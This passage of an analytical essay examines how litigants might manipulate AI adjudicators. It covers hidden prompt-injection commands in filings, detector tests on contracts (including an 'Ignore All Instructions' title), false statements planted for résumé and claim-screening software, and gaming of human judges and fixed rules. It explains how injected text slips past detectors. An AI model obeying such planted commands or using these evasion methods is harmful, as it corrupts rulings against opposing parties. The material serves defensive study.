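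These two rates allow a rough estimate of the lost accuracy. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 claims contain a hidden command, and that every successful command turns a right decision into a wrong one. At a 50% success rate, the commands cause 50 wrong decisions, which lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. At 2%, they cause two. An AI that began five points ahead of human judges would still be at least 4.5 points ahead. At the 50% success rate, it would lose its whole lead only if 10% of claims contained hidden commands.

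However, the share of filings with hidden commands would rise above 1% if half the commands worked and courts rarely caught anyone using them. The commands would probably also be more common in weak claims with a lot of money at stake.

### How well detectors work

Most of the hidden text in these cases is easy to remove. An operator can turn each page into an image and have software read the words from it, so the model receives roughly what a person would see. Sagin writes that only a minority of systems rely on this method alone, and that modern ones tend to extract the stored text directly. The operator can also compare the stored text with the visible page. Bush and Gray advise treating a mismatch only as a reason to look more closely, because scanned documents and accessibility features can contain invisible text for legitimate reasons.

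Neither method catches a visible command, perhaps deep in a 400-page exhibit. Companies offer prompt injection detectors for this purpose, which are small AI models that check text before it reaches the main system. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), who all work at Ivo AI, a company that uses LLMs to review contracts, tested eleven of these detectors on legal contracts. Contracts are a useful stand-in for filings because they are long, adversaries often write them, and they contain many legitimate instructions.

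The researchers ran the detectors on two sets of unaltered contracts, 683 from Ivo's own work and 510 from a public collection, and counted the false alarms. They then took 60 contracts from each set, made nine altered versions of each, every one with a different planted command, and compared the detectors' scores for each altered version and its original. A detector that guessed would score the altered version higher half the time. The table shows results on the public contracts for four of the detectors and for two general-purpose LLMs told to look for planted text.

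| System | Unaltered contracts wrongly flagged | Altered version scored higher than original |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 100% | 56% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43% | 52% |
| Horizon Labs | 12% | 89% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 100% |

Some detectors flagged almost everything and others almost nothing. Horizon Labs' detector, the best of the eleven on this measure, was partly reacting to edits to the contract, since it also scored contracts with harmless additions above the originals 73% of the time. A list of five suspicious phrase patterns caught 22% of the planted commands with hardly any false alarms, and none of the eleven detectors beat it on both counts. Heimann and colleagues also reworded commands without changing their purpose, and found that most detectors responded mainly to the wording.

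The error rates matter more when few filings contain commands. If an operator allowed the Horizon Labs detector to flag only 1% of innocent filings, it would catch about 32% of the planted commands. If 100 of 10,000 filings contained a command, it would catch 32, miss 68 and flag 99 innocent filings. About three out of four alarms would be false, and a clerk who had checked several false alarms in a row might stop looking carefully.

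The LLMs did much better. The researchers also had Haiku screen every contract and Opus check only those Haiku flagged. On Ivo's own contracts, this caught 90% of the planted commands with no false alarms, and it cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus on every contract.

These results probably overstate how well detection would work against actual attackers. Heimann and colleagues used a fixed set of commands and didn't revise them to get past the LLM detectors, as a party with a private copy of a detector could. An LLM detector also has to process the suspicious text, so a command might manipulate the detector too. The test excluded text that is invisible on the page. It measured only detection, so it doesn't show how many of the undetected commands would have changed a model's answer.

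### False statements written for the machine

A party can also add false information for the system to rely on instead of a command. Detectors trained to find commands often miss this. Evidence from hiring suggests that people may even prefer it. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* describes a study of nearly 200,000 real résumés, of which about 1% contained hidden text meant to influence screening software. In more than 90% of those, the hidden text contained no instruction, only material such as invented skills, false work history and copied job descriptions. Search Engine Journal adds that the researchers considered their figures conservative and that the practice had grown over the previous few years.

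Heimann and colleagues ran a similar test with planted statements that an issue was already settled or outside the scope of the review. None of the eleven detectors identified these statements. The LLMs caught some, and in this case the cheaper model caught more than the stronger one.

A false statement that gets past a detector may still have no effect. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which planted comments claiming that computer code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. Those models could examine the code, whereas a model deciding a dispute often can't check what a party says happened. LLMs did far worse when Molfetta and colleagues gave them altered legal texts. False material is probably most dangerous when it replaces the evidence the system would need to check it.

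The best safeguard depends on whether a person can see the text and whether it contains a command:

| | Invisible on the page | Visible on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Process only what the page shows | LLM detectors; the opponent can also object |
| False statement | Process only what the page shows | Check it against other evidence; the opponent can also object |

A visible false statement can also deceive a human judge, so it puts the AI at a particular disadvantage only if the AI is easier to deceive or has fewer means of checking. A statement hidden from human readers affects only the AI, and neither the judge nor the opponent can correct it. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator has a partial safeguard, because both parties can correct its summaries of the evidence before it drafts an award. An opponent might notice an invented fact in a summary even without knowing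 how it got there. But the parties don't see the system's later analysis of the issues, so they could not notice a command that affected only that stage.

### What the detected cases show

The court cases show that some litigants want to manipulate AI and believe it might work, but not that it does. The defendant in Parauapebas never filed a defense, and Spader found that the hidden text had no effect on any ruling because the court did not use AI to review filings. Elliott had acted only on a suspicion that it did. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* notes that courts don't always disclose how they use AI, so other litigants may be guessing too. Being able to find out what an adjudicator responds to therefore matters less here, because adding a hidden sentence takes so little effort that litigants may try it even if it will probably fail.

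The known cases are also a biased sample. In Elliott's case, and perhaps in Parauapebas, the hidden text was found because it left visible traces in the document. A more careful attempt would leave fewer traces, and a successful one would produce a decision that looked like any other. Nobody knows how many such attempts courts have missed, if any.

Courts could get a much better estimate of how common hidden instructions are by searching their archives. Sagin writes that Codex, Brazil's national store of court data, held about 3.6 billion documents as plain text in 2023, and that an audit could easily find hidden commands in them. To measure the effect of these commands, a court would also have to rerun its AI on the affected filings with the hidden text removed and count how many outputs changed.

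### Whom sanctions deter

A sanction deters someone only if it costs them more, on average, than they expect to gain. Suppose that a hidden command would raise a party's chance of winning by p, that the court detects it with probability d, and that the fine is 10% of the claim, as in Parauapebas. If a detected command gains nothing, the attempt pays when

(1 − d) × p > d × 0.1.

If the court catches half of all attempts, the command must raise the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points to be worthwhile, but just over one point is enough if the court catches one in ten. A fine of this size therefore deters very little if courts rarely find the text.

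A lawyer who receives 30% of the award but pays the whole fine needs a gain of more than 33 points to come out ahead when the court catches half of all attempts. The lawyer may also lose clients or, as the provisional suspension in Rondônia shows, the right to practice. Bush and Gray add that American lawyers have professional duties of candor and fairness that don't bind people who represent themselves.

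Someone who goes to court once has no license to lose and no later cases in which a bad reputation would matter. A fine may also mean little to a person who can't pay it. Elliott's sanction was the inconvenience of filing on paper, and he had already ignored an explicit warning. The worker in Parauapebas paid nothing for what his lawyers did and would have benefited if it had worked.

Even so, the prospect of professional discipline has not stopped every lawyer, since all the Brazilian sanctions described here fell on lawyers. The Parauapebas petition dates from 2025, before any court had announced such a fine, and some of the other lawyers may also have filed too early to know the risk.

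A court could deter one-time litigants by dismissing their claims, but some of those claims will be valid. Elliott's hidden text did not make his allegations false. A court that punishes a litigant by rejecting a valid claim makes the kind of error an accurate adjudicator is supposed to avoid.

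## Changing conduct, procedure and the choice of cases

Parties can also adapt before anyone writes a brief, by changing what they do, what records they create, which procedural moves they make, and which disputes they settle. The resulting file can look entirely ordinary, whereas a hidden command leaves something for a court to find. The best evidence that people adapt in this way comes from decision rules much simpler than an LLM.

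### Drug weights at a sentencing threshold

Under US federal law, trafficking enough crack cocaine carries a mandatory minimum sentence of ten years. In August 2010, the Fair Sentencing Act raised the amount that triggers this minimum from 50 grams to 280. Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, used the change to test whether anyone adjusts the recorded amount to reach the threshold. The new threshold is useful for this test because 280 is not a round number and recorded amounts had not clustered there before.

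Tuttle analyzed 50,273 crack cases sentenced from 1999 to 2015. The share recorded at 280 to 290 grams rose from 0.5% under the old threshold to 3.8% under the new one, or about 300 extra cases among the 9,020 sentenced after the change.

Testing the new threshold on the old files would have underestimated the share of defendants who would meet it. By Tuttle's figures, which leave out cases of a kilogram or more, 9.5% of defendants had a recorded amount of at least 280 grams under the old threshold, compared with 14.1% under the new one. The cluster just above 280 grams accounts for 3.3 of the 4.6 extra percentage points, and the rest may reflect a separate trend in large cases.

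The recorded amount can differ from what the police seized. Prosecutors may add drugs that an informant describes, or attribute everything a group sold to each of its members. To find out who caused the cluster, Tuttle looked for it at each stage of a case. Seizure records had no cluster at 280 grams, which suggests that dealers and police did not cause it, but prosecutors' case files did have one. About 30% of the prosecutors with at least ten drug cases after the change had an unusual share of cases at the threshold, and estimates from other statistical methods ranged from 22% to 30%.

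Prosecutors seem to have learned the habit from each other. Those whose cases had clustered at the old 50-gram threshold tended to have clusters at the new one too, and those who changed districts tended to keep the habit. After one of them arrived, colleagues in the new district began to do it more, and they did not stop when the newcomer left. Few prosecutors changed districts, so this evidence is only suggestive.

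It is harder to say whether the prosecutors were gaming the threshold. If a defendant really had sold 280 grams, a prosecutor who took the trouble to prove it was giving the court a more accurate case. But until 2013, a judge only had to find such amounts more likely than not. That year the Supreme Court ruled in *Alleyne v. United States* that a jury must find them beyond a reasonable doubt. The share of cases at 280 to 290 grams in the prosecutors' files fell from 9.1% in 2011–2013 to 6.8% in 2014–2016, and Tuttle concludes that some of the amounts had rested on evidence too weak for a jury. The Attorney General also told prosecutors in August 2013 to go easier on some low-level defendants, but most of the defendants at the threshold had criminal records too long to qualify.

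After the change, the share of cases at the threshold rose by 3.4 percentage points for black and Hispanic defendants and by 1.4 points for white defendants, although before 2010 the recorded amounts between 60 and 280 grams had been distributed almost identically for the two groups. A fairness test on the old files would have missed this disparity because prosecutors created it in responding to the new rule.

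The prosecutors were responding to a single number printed in a statute, not to a machine's decisions, and that number is much easier to target than anything an LLM responds to. They were also repeat players and had lawful ways to change the number. The study is strong evidence that a party with all these advantages will adapt, but weaker evidence of how a contractor with one claim before an AI arbitrator would behave.

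### Medical records written for Colossus

Colossus is a program that insurers use to value injuries, mainly pain and suffering, for which there is no bill. It only recommends a range, which an adjuster then uses to negotiate a settlement. By 2002, twelve of the twenty largest insurers in North America used Colossus, according to *Use of Colossus to Measure the General Damages of a Personal Injury* (Bonnett, 2005), a law review note that defends the insurers.

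The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) contains an agreement between Allstate, a large American insurer, and state regulators who had examined its use of the program. It describes how a claim becomes a number:

1. The adjuster enters details from the medical records, choosing from about 600 injury profiles and answering the program's questions about treatment and prognosis.
2. About 10,000 rules turn these entries into severity points, from zero to hundreds of thousands.
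3. A curve converts the points into a range of dollar amounts. The insurer redraws the curve from time to time to match its recent settlements.

Mark Romano was Allstate's leading Colossus expert before joining the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. In *Low Ball*, Romano and Hunter (2012) describe the final prognosis as a critical entry. Colossus recommends more for a patient whose doctor expects more treatment than for one whose complaint has been resolved. It also has entries for medication, restricted movement and gaps in treatment.

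The vendor required insurers to keep the program's workings confidential, but claimants' lawyers obtained information about them through lawsuits and shared it, as Bonnett recounts. By 2000, a Colossus manual was available through a trial lawyers' group. One lawyer published a demand letter (a claimant's request to the insurer for money) addressed to Colossus instead of the adjuster. A 2003 training video, *Secrets to Increasing Colossus Settlements*, included a sample letter advising new clients to document any activities their injuries prevented. Regulators took longer to examine the program. PropertyCasualty360 (2010) quoted a New York insurance official who said it had been a "black box to regulators".

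A small industry grew up around this knowledge. Great Demands (2009), a business that wrote demand letters for lawyers, advertised that it would get all of a client's "value drivers" into the system. Attorney at Law Magazine's *Demand Letters* tells lawyers to replace eloquent prose with the data that adjusters type in. The American Chiropractor's *Colossus Hurts Our P.I. Cases!* (2019) offers chiropractors a way to counter the program and get more referrals. In January 2026, the legal training company BARBRI was still running a course for injury lawyers on "Colossus-type" software.

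Most of this advice would improve a claim. If a patient can no longer lift a child and the doctor never wrote it down, the insurer will undervalue the injury, and a letter prompting the patient to mention it corrects the error. Advice from the law firm Brauns Law is more ambiguous. It tells people whose shoulder pain spreads to the neck to make sure their records list both a neck injury and a shoulder injury, and to describe their pain to their doctors that way. Two entries might describe the injury more accurately than one, or they might count the same pain twice.

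In either case, the patient's words change the medical record itself. An automated adjudicator or a human adjuster who checked the demand letter against the record would find that they matched. To detect the change, either would need to know what the patient would have told the doctor if nobody had mentioned the software.

There is good evidence that lawyers studied Colossus and taught each other to write for it, but none of these sources measures whether doing so raised payments. The regulators who examined Allstate came closest to having the necessary data. They collected information on nearly two million claims and interviewed more than forty current and former employees. But they were investigating whether the insurer underpaid claims, and they decided not to review individual claim files. Their findings do not mention lawyers tailoring claims to the program.

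The insurers could also change the inputs. Romano and Hunter describe adjusters who followed instructions to record a herniated disc as a less serious soft tissue injury, or to mark a complaint as resolved when the medical records suggested otherwise. They also cite court documents in which the vendor promoted average savings of about 20%. The regulators did not identify any institutional underpayment at Allstate, but Romano and Hunter consider the regulators' examination inadequate, partly because it did not assess how adjusters entered the data.

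Periodically redrawing the curve from the insurer's own settlements is an imperfect defense against padded records, because it either penalizes claimants who did not adapt or confirms the gains of those who did. In an invented example, a typical neck injury scores 100 points and settles for $10,000, or $100 a point. Lawyers then learn to document the same injury so that it scores 125 points. If adjusters still pay $10,000 because they think the injury is worth that much, a point will be worth $80 on the next curve, and a claimant with the same injury but an ordinary record will be offered $8,000. If adjusters instead follow the program and pay $12,500, a point will still be worth $100 on the new curve, and padded records will continue to bring higher settlements.

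### Costly moves within the rules

Litigants can also win by making a case too slow or expensive for the other side to continue. *LegalSim* explores this by simulating lawsuits in which a plaintiff program and a defendant program take turns choosing procedural moves.

At each turn, the state of the lawsuit includes each side's budget, costs, accumulated burden, sanctions and merits, and also the judge's tendencies and the history of the case. A program chooses one of 13 actions, such as requesting documents, filing a motion, asking for sanctions or offering to settle. The rules can temporarily block some actions. For example, if a defendant files for bankruptcy, no one can file motions or demand documents for the next 60 turns.

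The experiment compared four policies, or ways of choosing a move. The simplest followed hand-written rules. The second asked GPT-4o what to do. The third was a "contextual bandit", a simple learning program that chose a general tactic, such as delay, and had GPT-4o pick a move to fit it. The fourth used a reinforcement learning method called PPO, which learns by trial and error. Its reward on each turn was

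0.20 × (increase in the opponent's burden) − 0.01 × (increase in its own cost) − 0.01 × (increase in its own burden),

with 5 points added at the end if the plaintiff won and 5 subtracted if the defendant won. Imposing 25 units of burden was thus worth as much as the bonus for a plaintiff's victory. Since the reward paid so well for burdening the opponent, it would be no surprise if the program learned to do it.

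In the table of results, the win rate counts a settlement as half a win. The Bradley–Terry rating estimates each policy's strength from matches in which every policy played every other. The pressure score rises when a policy inflates its opponent's costs, imposes more burden than it bears, or pushes for settlement with a weak case.

| Policy | Win rate | Bradley–Terry rating | Pressure score |
|---|---|---|---|
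| PPO | 74% | −97.6 | About 1 |
| Contextual bandit | 57% | 99.6 | About 1 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43% | 95.9 | About 11 |
| Hand-written rules | 25% | −97.9 | About 24 |

PPO has the highest win rate but a rating almost as low as that of the hand-written rules, probably because it trained only against those rules. In the matches among all four policies, they were the only opponent it had an advantage over. A party that practices against one kind of opponent may similarly do badly against others, so the 74% figure should not be taken as a general measure of how well procedural gaming works.

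The hand-written rules put the most pressure on opponents and had the lowest win rate. But some individual sequences of moves look like tactics a litigant might use. In one, a program repeatedly requested moderate numbers of documents, which raised the other side's costs, and made settlement offers between requests. Each request was small enough to avoid a sanction.

The paper's table does not show that harsher sanctions reduced the pressure, although according to its text they reliably did. When the judge's tendency to impose sanctions rose from 0.10 to 0.90, the average pressure score went from 24.6 to 25.7, a change well within the margin of error.

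The judge in these simulations is a set of probabilities and does not process any argument. The permissive version grants motions with probability 0.65 and the strict version with probability 0.35. *LegalSim* therefore tests whether a set of procedural rules can be exploited, which would matter just as much before a human judge, and provides no evidence that an AI judge is easier to exploit.

An AI judge might still change the incentives if it also ruled on procedure. Suppose it always imposed a sanction at the sixth unnecessary request for documents and never earlier. Parties who found this out would send five, much as prosecutors recorded 280 grams. With a human judge, they would be less sure when a sanction would come and might stop at two. A documents-only process like the AI Arbitrator's offers fewer opportunities for such tactics, because most of the costly moves in *LegalSim* are part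 of ordinary litigation.

### Which disputes reach a decision

Parties settle most disputes, so the cases that a court decides are an unusual sample. George Priest and Benjamin Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) gives the classic explanation. In their model, each dispute has a strength, and the court finds for the plaintiff if that strength is above a fixed standard. Neither side knows the strength exactly, so each estimates it with some error and works out the plaintiff's chance of winning.

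Call the plaintiff's figure p and the defendant's d. If J is the amount at stake and a decision would cost each side c, they cannot settle when pJ − c is more than dJ + c, which means that

p − d > 2c ÷ J.

For the contractor and the owner in the earlier settlement example, the limit was 20 percentage points, and their estimates were 30 points apart.

Such a large disagreement is unlikely when a case is clear. If the plaintiff's case is very strong, both sides will put the plaintiff's chance of winning near 100%, even if they differ somewhat on how strong the case is. When a case is close to the standard, a small difference between their estimates can put them on opposite sides of it, so each party expects to win. The cases that reach a decision are therefore mostly close ones.

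If both sides can forecast a consistent adjudicator's decisions, more disputes settle and the remaining ones are even more closely balanced. This changes the system's measured accuracy. In another invented example, human judges decide 600 clear cases and 400 close ones. An AI tested on these files gets 98% of the clear cases and 70% of the close ones right, for an overall accuracy of 87%. After the AI takes over, parties settle 550 of the clear cases and 100 of the close ones.

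| | Test on old files | Cases that reach the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 600 | 50 |
| Close cases | 400 | 300 |
| Correct decisions | 868 | 259 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 74% |

The AI's accuracy falls by 13 points, although it is just as good at each kind of case as before and nobody has gamed it. The fall also does not mean that people are worse off. If the parties to the 550 clear cases settled on roughly the terms the AI would have ordered, and those terms were right, they got the correct result sooner and more cheaply. To compare the AI with human judges fairly, an evaluator would have to give both the same new cases, because their records on their own dockets also depend on how difficult those cases were.

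Settlement can also hide mistakes, because parties may settle a clear case even when the outcome they predict is an error. Suppose that an AI always rejects claims for extra work agreed by telephone, including valid ones. Once contractors know this, they will accept very little for such claims or never file them. The error will then not appear in any award, and the AI's measured accuracy may even rise. For the same reason, the share of cases that claimants win is a poor measure of whether a system favors one side. Priest and Klein predicted that, if both sides have the same amount at stake, this share will approach one half as the parties' predictions improve, whatever standard the court applies. A court that became harsher toward claimants could therefore still find for them in about half of the cases it decides, because weaker claims would settle for less or disappear.

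The prediction depends on both sides being equally well informed. Steven Shavell showed in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (1996) that when one side knows more than the other, claimants may win any share of the decided cases. Parties before an automated adjudicator may have unequal access to forecasts of its decisions. An insurer with a good private copy of the system could settle the claims it expects to lose and contest the rest. It would then win most of its decided cases even if the system treated both sides identically.

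An accurate simulator of the adjudicator might leave it with especially difficult cases. If the model gives the same answer every time, both parties can learn that answer and settle, even when the legal question is hard. The remaining disputes would tend to be those in which the answer changes with the wording or order of the arguments, as it did in some of the persuasion experiments. Tuning a brief is most likely to help in these cases, so a system could face more gaming per case as its caseload shrinks. The size of this effect is unknown, since people also refuse to settle because they are angry, want to set an example, or expect new evidence.

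### Choosing an AI forum

Parties can also choose whether to use an AI adjudicator when it requires their consent. A party that expects the AI to favor its case will propose it, much as litigants seek out favorable human judges, but the other side can refuse to use the AI Arbitrator.

If both sides can forecast the result, each side's power to refuse a forum limits how much the other can gain from it. Suppose again that $100,000 is at stake and that ordinary arbitration costs each side $10,000. If the AI saves 35%, as the American Arbitration Association reports, each side saves $3,500. An owner who cares only about money will agree to the AI if it raises the contractor's chance of winning by less than 3.5 percentage points. Above that, the owner's expected loss exceeds the saving. The contractor will likewise refuse if the AI lowers her chance by more than 3.5 points.

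For a $20,000 claim with the same costs, the margin would be 17.5 points, because the saving is large compared with the amount at stake. Consent is therefore a weaker safeguard in small cases, which are the first to be automated. A claimant who badly needs the money may accept even worse odds for a quicker decision.

The right to refuse an AI adjudicator protects only parties who can tell when to use it. An insurer or a large contractor could run each dispute through a simulator and propose the AI only where it expects an advantage. A subcontractor in a first dispute sees a cheaper, faster service and has no reason to suspect that the offer reflects her opponent's expected advantage. If she knew that her opponent had tested the case, she could treat the proposal as a warning. A standard contract that committed both sides to the AI in advance would stop either side from choosing case by case,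 but the company could still have chosen the AI because it expected to do better there on average.

It is hard to predict whether this kind of selection would raise or lower the AI's accuracy. If companies proposed the AI mainly for disputes they plainly deserved to win, the cases would be easier than the test files, and the AI would look better than it did in testing. If they proposed it for disputes in which they were wrong but the AI tended to side with them, it would look worse to anyone who knew the right answers. Either way, the parties' choices would make the new cases differ from the old awards on which the association trained its system.

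## How far parties already adapt to human judges

Litigants studied and chose their judges long before they could use AI. If they can game human judges as easily as automated ones, the objection to historical comparisons is much weaker, because adaptation makes the machine less accurate than human judges only if its accuracy drops more than theirs does, by more than its original lead. American patent litigation shows how strongly parties can respond to a single human judge whose habits they know.

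### Patent cases in Waco

A patent owner can sue an American company in any federal district where the company has a regular place of business. The Western District of Texas includes Austin, so many technology companies can be sued there. Until 2022, the district assigned every civil case filed in its Waco division to that division's only judge. From September 2018 this was Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, so a plaintiff who filed in Waco knew who would hear the case.

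Judge Albright publicized his interest in patent cases through interviews and speeches. His default schedule brought them to trial in about 18 months, roughly as long as the US Patent and Trademark Office takes to review a patent's validity. The office often declines to review a patent if the trial will come first, so an early trial date could protect a weak patent. Lawyers also believed that Albright rarely paused a case for such a review or transferred it to another court.

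Patent filings in the district rose from fewer than 6 a month before Albright's arrival to 76 a month in the year before July 2022, according to Ganglmair, Helmers and Love's *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* (2024). Albright was one of more than 600 federal district judges, but in 2021 he handled 23% of all patent cases filed in the country, according to Goodwin's *Chief Judge of Western District of Texas Changes Waco Patent Case Assignment* (2022).

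On July 25, 2022, the district's chief judge ordered Waco's patent cases to be randomly assigned among twelve judges. Albright's share of new, unrelated cases fell from 100% to an average of 11%. Ganglmair and colleagues estimate that filings fell by 71%, from 76 a month to 22, after allowing for trends in other districts. Most patent owners who had been suing in Waco stopped filing there.

The 71% figure probably exaggerates the fall. Helmers and Love excluded related cases from their count after the order, but apparently not from their count before it. Related cases still went to the judge who had the earlier case, and Goodwin (2023) reports that Albright received nearly half of Waco's new patent cases in the first seven months after the order. Bloomberg Law's *The West Texas Exodus in Patent Law Didn’t Materialize* reports that filings in the whole district fell by only 22%, from 82 a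 month in the first half of 2022 to 64 a month from August to December. Helmers and Love also received funding from a trade association for technology companies, which patent owners often sue.

The larger change came later, as plaintiffs moved to other judges they could be sure of getting. In the Eastern District of Texas, Judge Rodney Gilstrap hears 90% of the civil cases filed in Marshall. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Patent Pendulum Swings Back From West to Eastern District* (2024) quotes a patent lawyer who said plaintiffs wanted certainty, not the "roulette wheel" of the Western District.

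| Patent cases filed | Western District of Texas | Eastern District of Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Over 800 | Over 400 |
| Year to about July 2024 | Just over 400 | Over 900 |
| 2025 | 531 | 1,245 |

The 2025 figures come from a different database, which The Global Legal Post describes in *US district court patent filings hit 10-year high in 2025*. Judge Gilstrap alone oversaw 19% of new American patent litigation that year, according to RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Was Still on Top in 2025* (2026).

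Ganglmair and colleagues saw no clear sign that the missing Waco cases had gone elsewhere, but their data end in October 2023. In an earlier paper, *Welcome to Waco!* (2025), two of the three researchers, Helmers and Love, found that the chance to choose Albright had attracted some cases from other courts. They estimated that about a third of the cases would not otherwise have been filed at all.

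Other plaintiffs stayed in the Western District but switched divisions. One week after the Waco order took effect, David Counts, the only judge in Midland-Odessa, adopted patent rules based largely on Albright's. The order did not cover that division, and Counts's patent caseload doubled in 2024, according to RPX's *West Texas Reforms Trimmed Judge Albright's Caseload in 2024* (2025). A few months before Albright left the bench in August 2026, Scherer (2026) reported in *Texas court order reshapes patent venue strategy after Albright pullback* that a new assignment order made Counts an option for plaintiffs who wanted to be certain of their judge.

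It is harder to say how much of this was gaming. Some lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Judge Albright’s Exit to Reverberate Among Texas Patent Cases* (2026) valued Albright's clear procedures and knowledge of patent law, and an expert judge may well decide more accurately. But after the order, the patents that owners asserted in Waco showed some signs of being more likely to be valid, which suggests that the certainty of getting Albright had attracted weaker patents. Several other measures of patent quality showed no significant change.

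Random assignment also let Ganglmair and colleagues compare Albright with other judges who received similar cases. Albright scheduled trials 212 days earlier on average, although this estimate rests on only 27 cases. Defendants before him were slightly less likely to ask to pause the case or to argue that the patent covered something that can't be patented. His cases settled about as often and as quickly as those before other judges, but the settlement terms are mostly confidential.

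Law360's *How Did Litigants Fare In Judge Albright's 55 Patent Trials?* reports that the trials split almost evenly between patent owners and accused infringers, which surprised many attorneys. The split is weak evidence that Albright was neutral, because Priest and Klein's model of settlement predicts a split near one half whatever standard a judge applies. Also, if a plaintiff uses an early trial date to obtain a settlement, the case never appears in the trial record.

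### Courts that compete for plaintiffs

Other judges attracted patent cases before Albright. *Forum Selling* (Klerman and Reilly 2016) argues that when plaintiffs can choose the court, a judge who wants more cases has a reason to favor plaintiffs. The motives it describes include prestige, re-election and benefits to the local economy. Even a few such judges can have a large effect, because plaintiffs will take a disproportionate share of cases to them. Judges in the Eastern District of Texas attracted patent owners through the rules on matters such as case assignment, transfer and summary judgment (a ruling without a trial). In 2014, the district had more than a quarter of the country's patent suits.

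*Forum Selling Abroad* describes similar competition in Germany, where patent and press law judges seem to attract cases mainly by interpreting procedural rules in plaintiffs' favor. Appeal courts have less opportunity to correct these interpretations than to correct errors about patent law itself.

Judge shopping also occurs in political cases. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026) describes how state attorneys general and interest groups have blocked federal policies on abortion, gun control and other subjects by suing where they could be certain of a sympathetic judge.

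An AI model gains nothing from a busier docket, so it is less exposed than a human judge in that respect, but its operator might be just as exposed. An arbitration provider that charges fees has a reason to please the companies that name it in thousands of contracts, and could do so by adjusting the system's instructions or being slow to fix a weakness that benefits them.

### Analytics on individual judges

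Litigants can also buy information about judges. Lex Machina, a legal analytics company, publishes the caseloads of individual judges. When the Waco order came out, its *Is this the end for Judge Alan Albright’s dominance* listed 2,524 patent cases for Albright and 331 for the next busiest judge in the district. One of the company's patent specialists told Legal Newsline that most companies and law firms in patent litigation prefer an experienced judge with "relatively consistent and forecastable outcomes".

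France has banned this kind of profiling. Article 33 of its 2019 justice reform forbids reusing the identities of judges or court clerks for "evaluating, analyzing or predicting their actual or supposed professional practices", as translated in the ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty*. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. The same reform made court decisions freely available online, which would otherwise have made profiling much easier.

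The law firm McCann FitzGerald says in *France Bans Analytics of Judges' Decisions* that the ban is meant to limit forum shopping. According to the blogger pommedeterresautee in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, judges' unions shared this concern, and some also feared that routinely comparing judges would put pressure on them through the media, their managers and their career prospects. They pointed to SupraLegem, a website that one union thought had stigmatized individual judges in its treatment of immigration cases.

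Critics consider the ban far too broad. Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019) objects that it covers traditional legal scholarship as well as statistics. The article traces the ban partly to a machine learning study of asylum cases, which found large differences between judges. Courts need to know if similar applicants get different results depending on the judge, but the statistics that would show this also help litigants choose between judges.

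Philippe Glaser, a lawyer in Paris, expected the ban to have little effect. Panels of judges decide most French cases, and he told Legal Futures that nobody can know in advance who will sit on one (*French law banning naming of judges “will not stop analytics”*). In Waco, by contrast, a plaintiff could act on what it knew about Albright just by filing there. A party that can't choose its judge can still use a profile to tailor its arguments once it learns who will decide.

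### How much difference a lawyer makes

Some of the best evidence on how far human decisions depend on advocates comes from Philadelphia. When murder defendants there could not afford a lawyer, courts gave every fifth case to the city's public defenders and the other four to court-appointed private lawyers. Courts assigned the cases in order of arrival, as beSpacific's *Innocence Project* explains, so neither their seriousness nor the strength of the evidence affected the assignment. The main dataset covered 3,412 defendants charged from 1994 onward, according to *Measuring the Effect of Defense Counsel on Homicide Case Outcomes* (2012), a report on the same research.

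Anderson and Heaton (2012) found in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* that public defenders' clients had a murder conviction rate 19% lower than appointed lawyers' clients. They were also 62% less likely to receive a life sentence, and their expected time in prison was 24% shorter. These reductions are relative, so if appointed lawyers' clients were convicted in half of murder cases, public defenders' clients would be convicted in about 40%.

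This is a large effect, but persuasion in court may explain only part of it. The explanations Anderson and Heaton discuss include conflicts of interest, appointed lawyers' relative isolation, and low pay for lawyers, investigators and experts. A lawyer who can pay an investigator may find a witness, which changes the evidence as well as the argument. Lawyers also advise clients on whether to plead guilty, and juries rather than judges decide many murder trials. The result therefore isn't comparable to Suttle and Lillis's figures for LLM judges, since the advocates in that study all worked from the same summary and could not investigate anything.

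The study also doesn't show that the better lawyers made the courts less accurate, because the researchers knew what the courts decided but not who was guilty. If the public defenders mostly prevented wrongful convictions, they made the courts more accurate, and the errors came from the weaker representation other defendants received.

### Private copies and past decisions

A litigant can test thirty drafts of a brief on a copy of an AI judge, but not on a human judge. Lawyers instead rehearse in front of colleagues or retired judges, which is slow and expensive, and the stand-in may not react as the real judge would. An LLM told to imitate a particular judge would be much cheaper, but it may be a poor guide. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like human judges, and none worked.

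A human judge's record also contains less information than its size suggests. Albright had thousands of patent cases but held only 55 patent trials in eight years. With so few trials, the margin of error on the patent owners' win rate is about 13 percentage points either way, and it is even harder to tell which arguments made the difference.

The plaintiffs in Waco did not need to solve that problem because they were responding to a published schedule and a reputation that Albright had encouraged. Their behavior is strong evidence that litigants exploit a human judge's known habits, but it does not show that they could discover a hidden sensitivity to the wording or order of a brief. Private testing makes such a sensitivity much easier to discover, and this is the clearest way in which an AI judge is more exposed than a human one.

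### How many cases one discovery affects

A trick that works on an AI judge may work in every case it decides, whereas human judges differ in what works on them. Suppose a law firm brings 120 similar cases a year, and a trick would be worth $2,000 in each case where it worked. If the court assigns the cases at random among twelve human judges and the trick works on only one of them, the firm can expect to gain $20,000 a year. If the trick works on an AI judge that decides all the cases, the firm would gain $240,000. If the trick cost $50,000 to discover, the firm would recover that within a year only against the AI.

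Human judges are less varied than this example assumes, because some influences work on most people. In the war crimes experiment that Posner and Saran reused, a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant affected the judges as a group. A lawyer who knows this doesn't have to find out separately what sways each judge.

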